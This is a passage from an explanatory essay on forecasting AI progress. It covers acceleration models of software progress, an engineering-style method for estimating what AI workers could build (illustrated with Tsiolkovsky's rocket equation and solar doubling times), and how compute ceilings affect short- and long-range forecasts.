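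In this model, the ceiling affects the pace of progress long before software reaches it. If r falls steadily from 1.2 to 0, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings. With a ceiling 12 orders of magnitude away, progress would therefore stop accelerating after two orders of magnitude. If r started at 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, acceleration would last more than eight. They warn that their rule for how r declines is very specific and could be wrong in either direction.

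The model gives about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Davidson and Houlden trust these figures much less than their general conclusion that progress could easily become three times as fast, but probably not thirty times.

To translate effective compute into capability, they use a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He estimates that a million-fold increase in effective compute could turn 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts into 30 million faster systems. Each would be ahead of the top human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a median expert.

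### What would a particular technology take?

A forecaster can avoid measuring superintelligence altogether by asking what a weaker and better-understood AI could build. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that people have thought hard about how good AI might become but much less about how difficult particular technologies are. It proposes three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely, such as a probe that can land in another star system, copy itself from local materials and launch the copies onwards.
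2. State what the AI can do. For example, assume a certain number of AI workers, each able to replace a human remote worker, and specify how fast they think and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long they would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Engineers have sometimes made good predictions about machines that nobody could yet build. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. His equation is

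final speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch / mass when the fuel is gone)

Escaping the Earth takes a speed of about 11.2 kilometres per second. The exhaust from burning hydrogen with oxygen leaves a rocket at roughly 4.4 kilometres per second, so the rocket has to weigh about 13 times as much at launch as it does empty. This is difficult but possible, especially if the rocket drops its empty tanks. If gunpowder exhaust leaves at 1 kilometre per second, the ratio is more than 70,000, which is hopeless. Tsiolkovsky could work this out without knowing who would build the rocket or when. Arthur C. Clarke similarly described how three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay signals around the world, about 19 years before engineers managed it.

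Epoch AI admits that it selected these examples to make its point and that the record might look much worse if we could see all the failed attempts. An engineering argument of this kind usually shows that there is a way to build something, which is easier than predicting when it will be built. The argument can also miss a practical problem that appears only once someone starts building.

The only public example Epoch AI found that adds explicit assumptions about AI is Damon Binder's work on energy. He designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with plentiful robot labour could build, and concluded that the system could double in size on a scale of weeks. Combining this doubling time with an estimate of how far growth could go gives an estimate of how long that growth would take. If each doubling took four weeks, the 3,000-fold growth in Forethought's estimate for solar power on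 Earth would take about 46 weeks, starting when the system supplied as much energy as the world uses today. Shortages of land or materials could make the later doublings much slower.

This method puts a lower bound on what a superintelligence could achieve. If a billion AI systems at the level of top human experts could develop a technology within five years, a billion smarter ones could too, but smarter ones might still succeed where the expert-level systems couldn't. A physical limit provides the upper bound. When the two bounds are close together, a forecaster can estimate fairly precisely what a superintelligence could achieve without knowing how it would think.

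### Seven orders of magnitude or ten?

The effect of a ceiling on a forecast depends on how fast AI approaches it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year. If we assume for simplicity that this growth continues unhindered until it reaches a ceiling and then stops, it would reach a ceiling seven orders of magnitude above today's level in seven years, and one ten orders above in ten years.

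In the accelerating case, the first tenfold increase also takes a year, but each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. The time needed for n orders of magnitude is then

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8ⁿ⁻¹ = 5 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) years

The table shows the total growth in orders of magnitude.

| Years from now | Steady growth, ceiling at 7 | Steady growth, ceiling at 10 | Accelerating growth, ceiling at 7 | Accelerating growth, ceiling at 10 |
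|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 10 |

The higher ceiling eventually allows a thousand times as much effective compute, but next year's forecast is the same in all four columns. The choice of ceiling makes no difference for seven years if growth is steady, but it makes a thousandfold difference by year five if growth accelerates. Without a ceiling, the accelerating curve would become infinite in year five, so the forecast for that year depends entirely on where the ceiling is.

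Real growth would probably slow down before it stopped. If it follows a logistic curve, the two ceilings change next year's steady-growth forecast by less than one part in a million. A harsher assumption, closer to Davidson and Houlden's, is that growth loses an equal share of its speed with every order of magnitude. Effective compute then grows 8.5-fold in the first year under the lower ceiling and 8.9-fold under the higher one, with or without acceleration. This difference of about 5% is much smaller than the error in Cotra's growth rate, which made her forecast for a single year too low by a factor of three.

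For a forecast one or two years ahead, research on the growth rate is therefore much more useful than research on the ceiling. For a five-year forecast, the priority depends on whether growth is accelerating, which the data may show fairly soon. If it is, the second tenfold increase takes about ten months instead of twelve, and the third takes less than eight.
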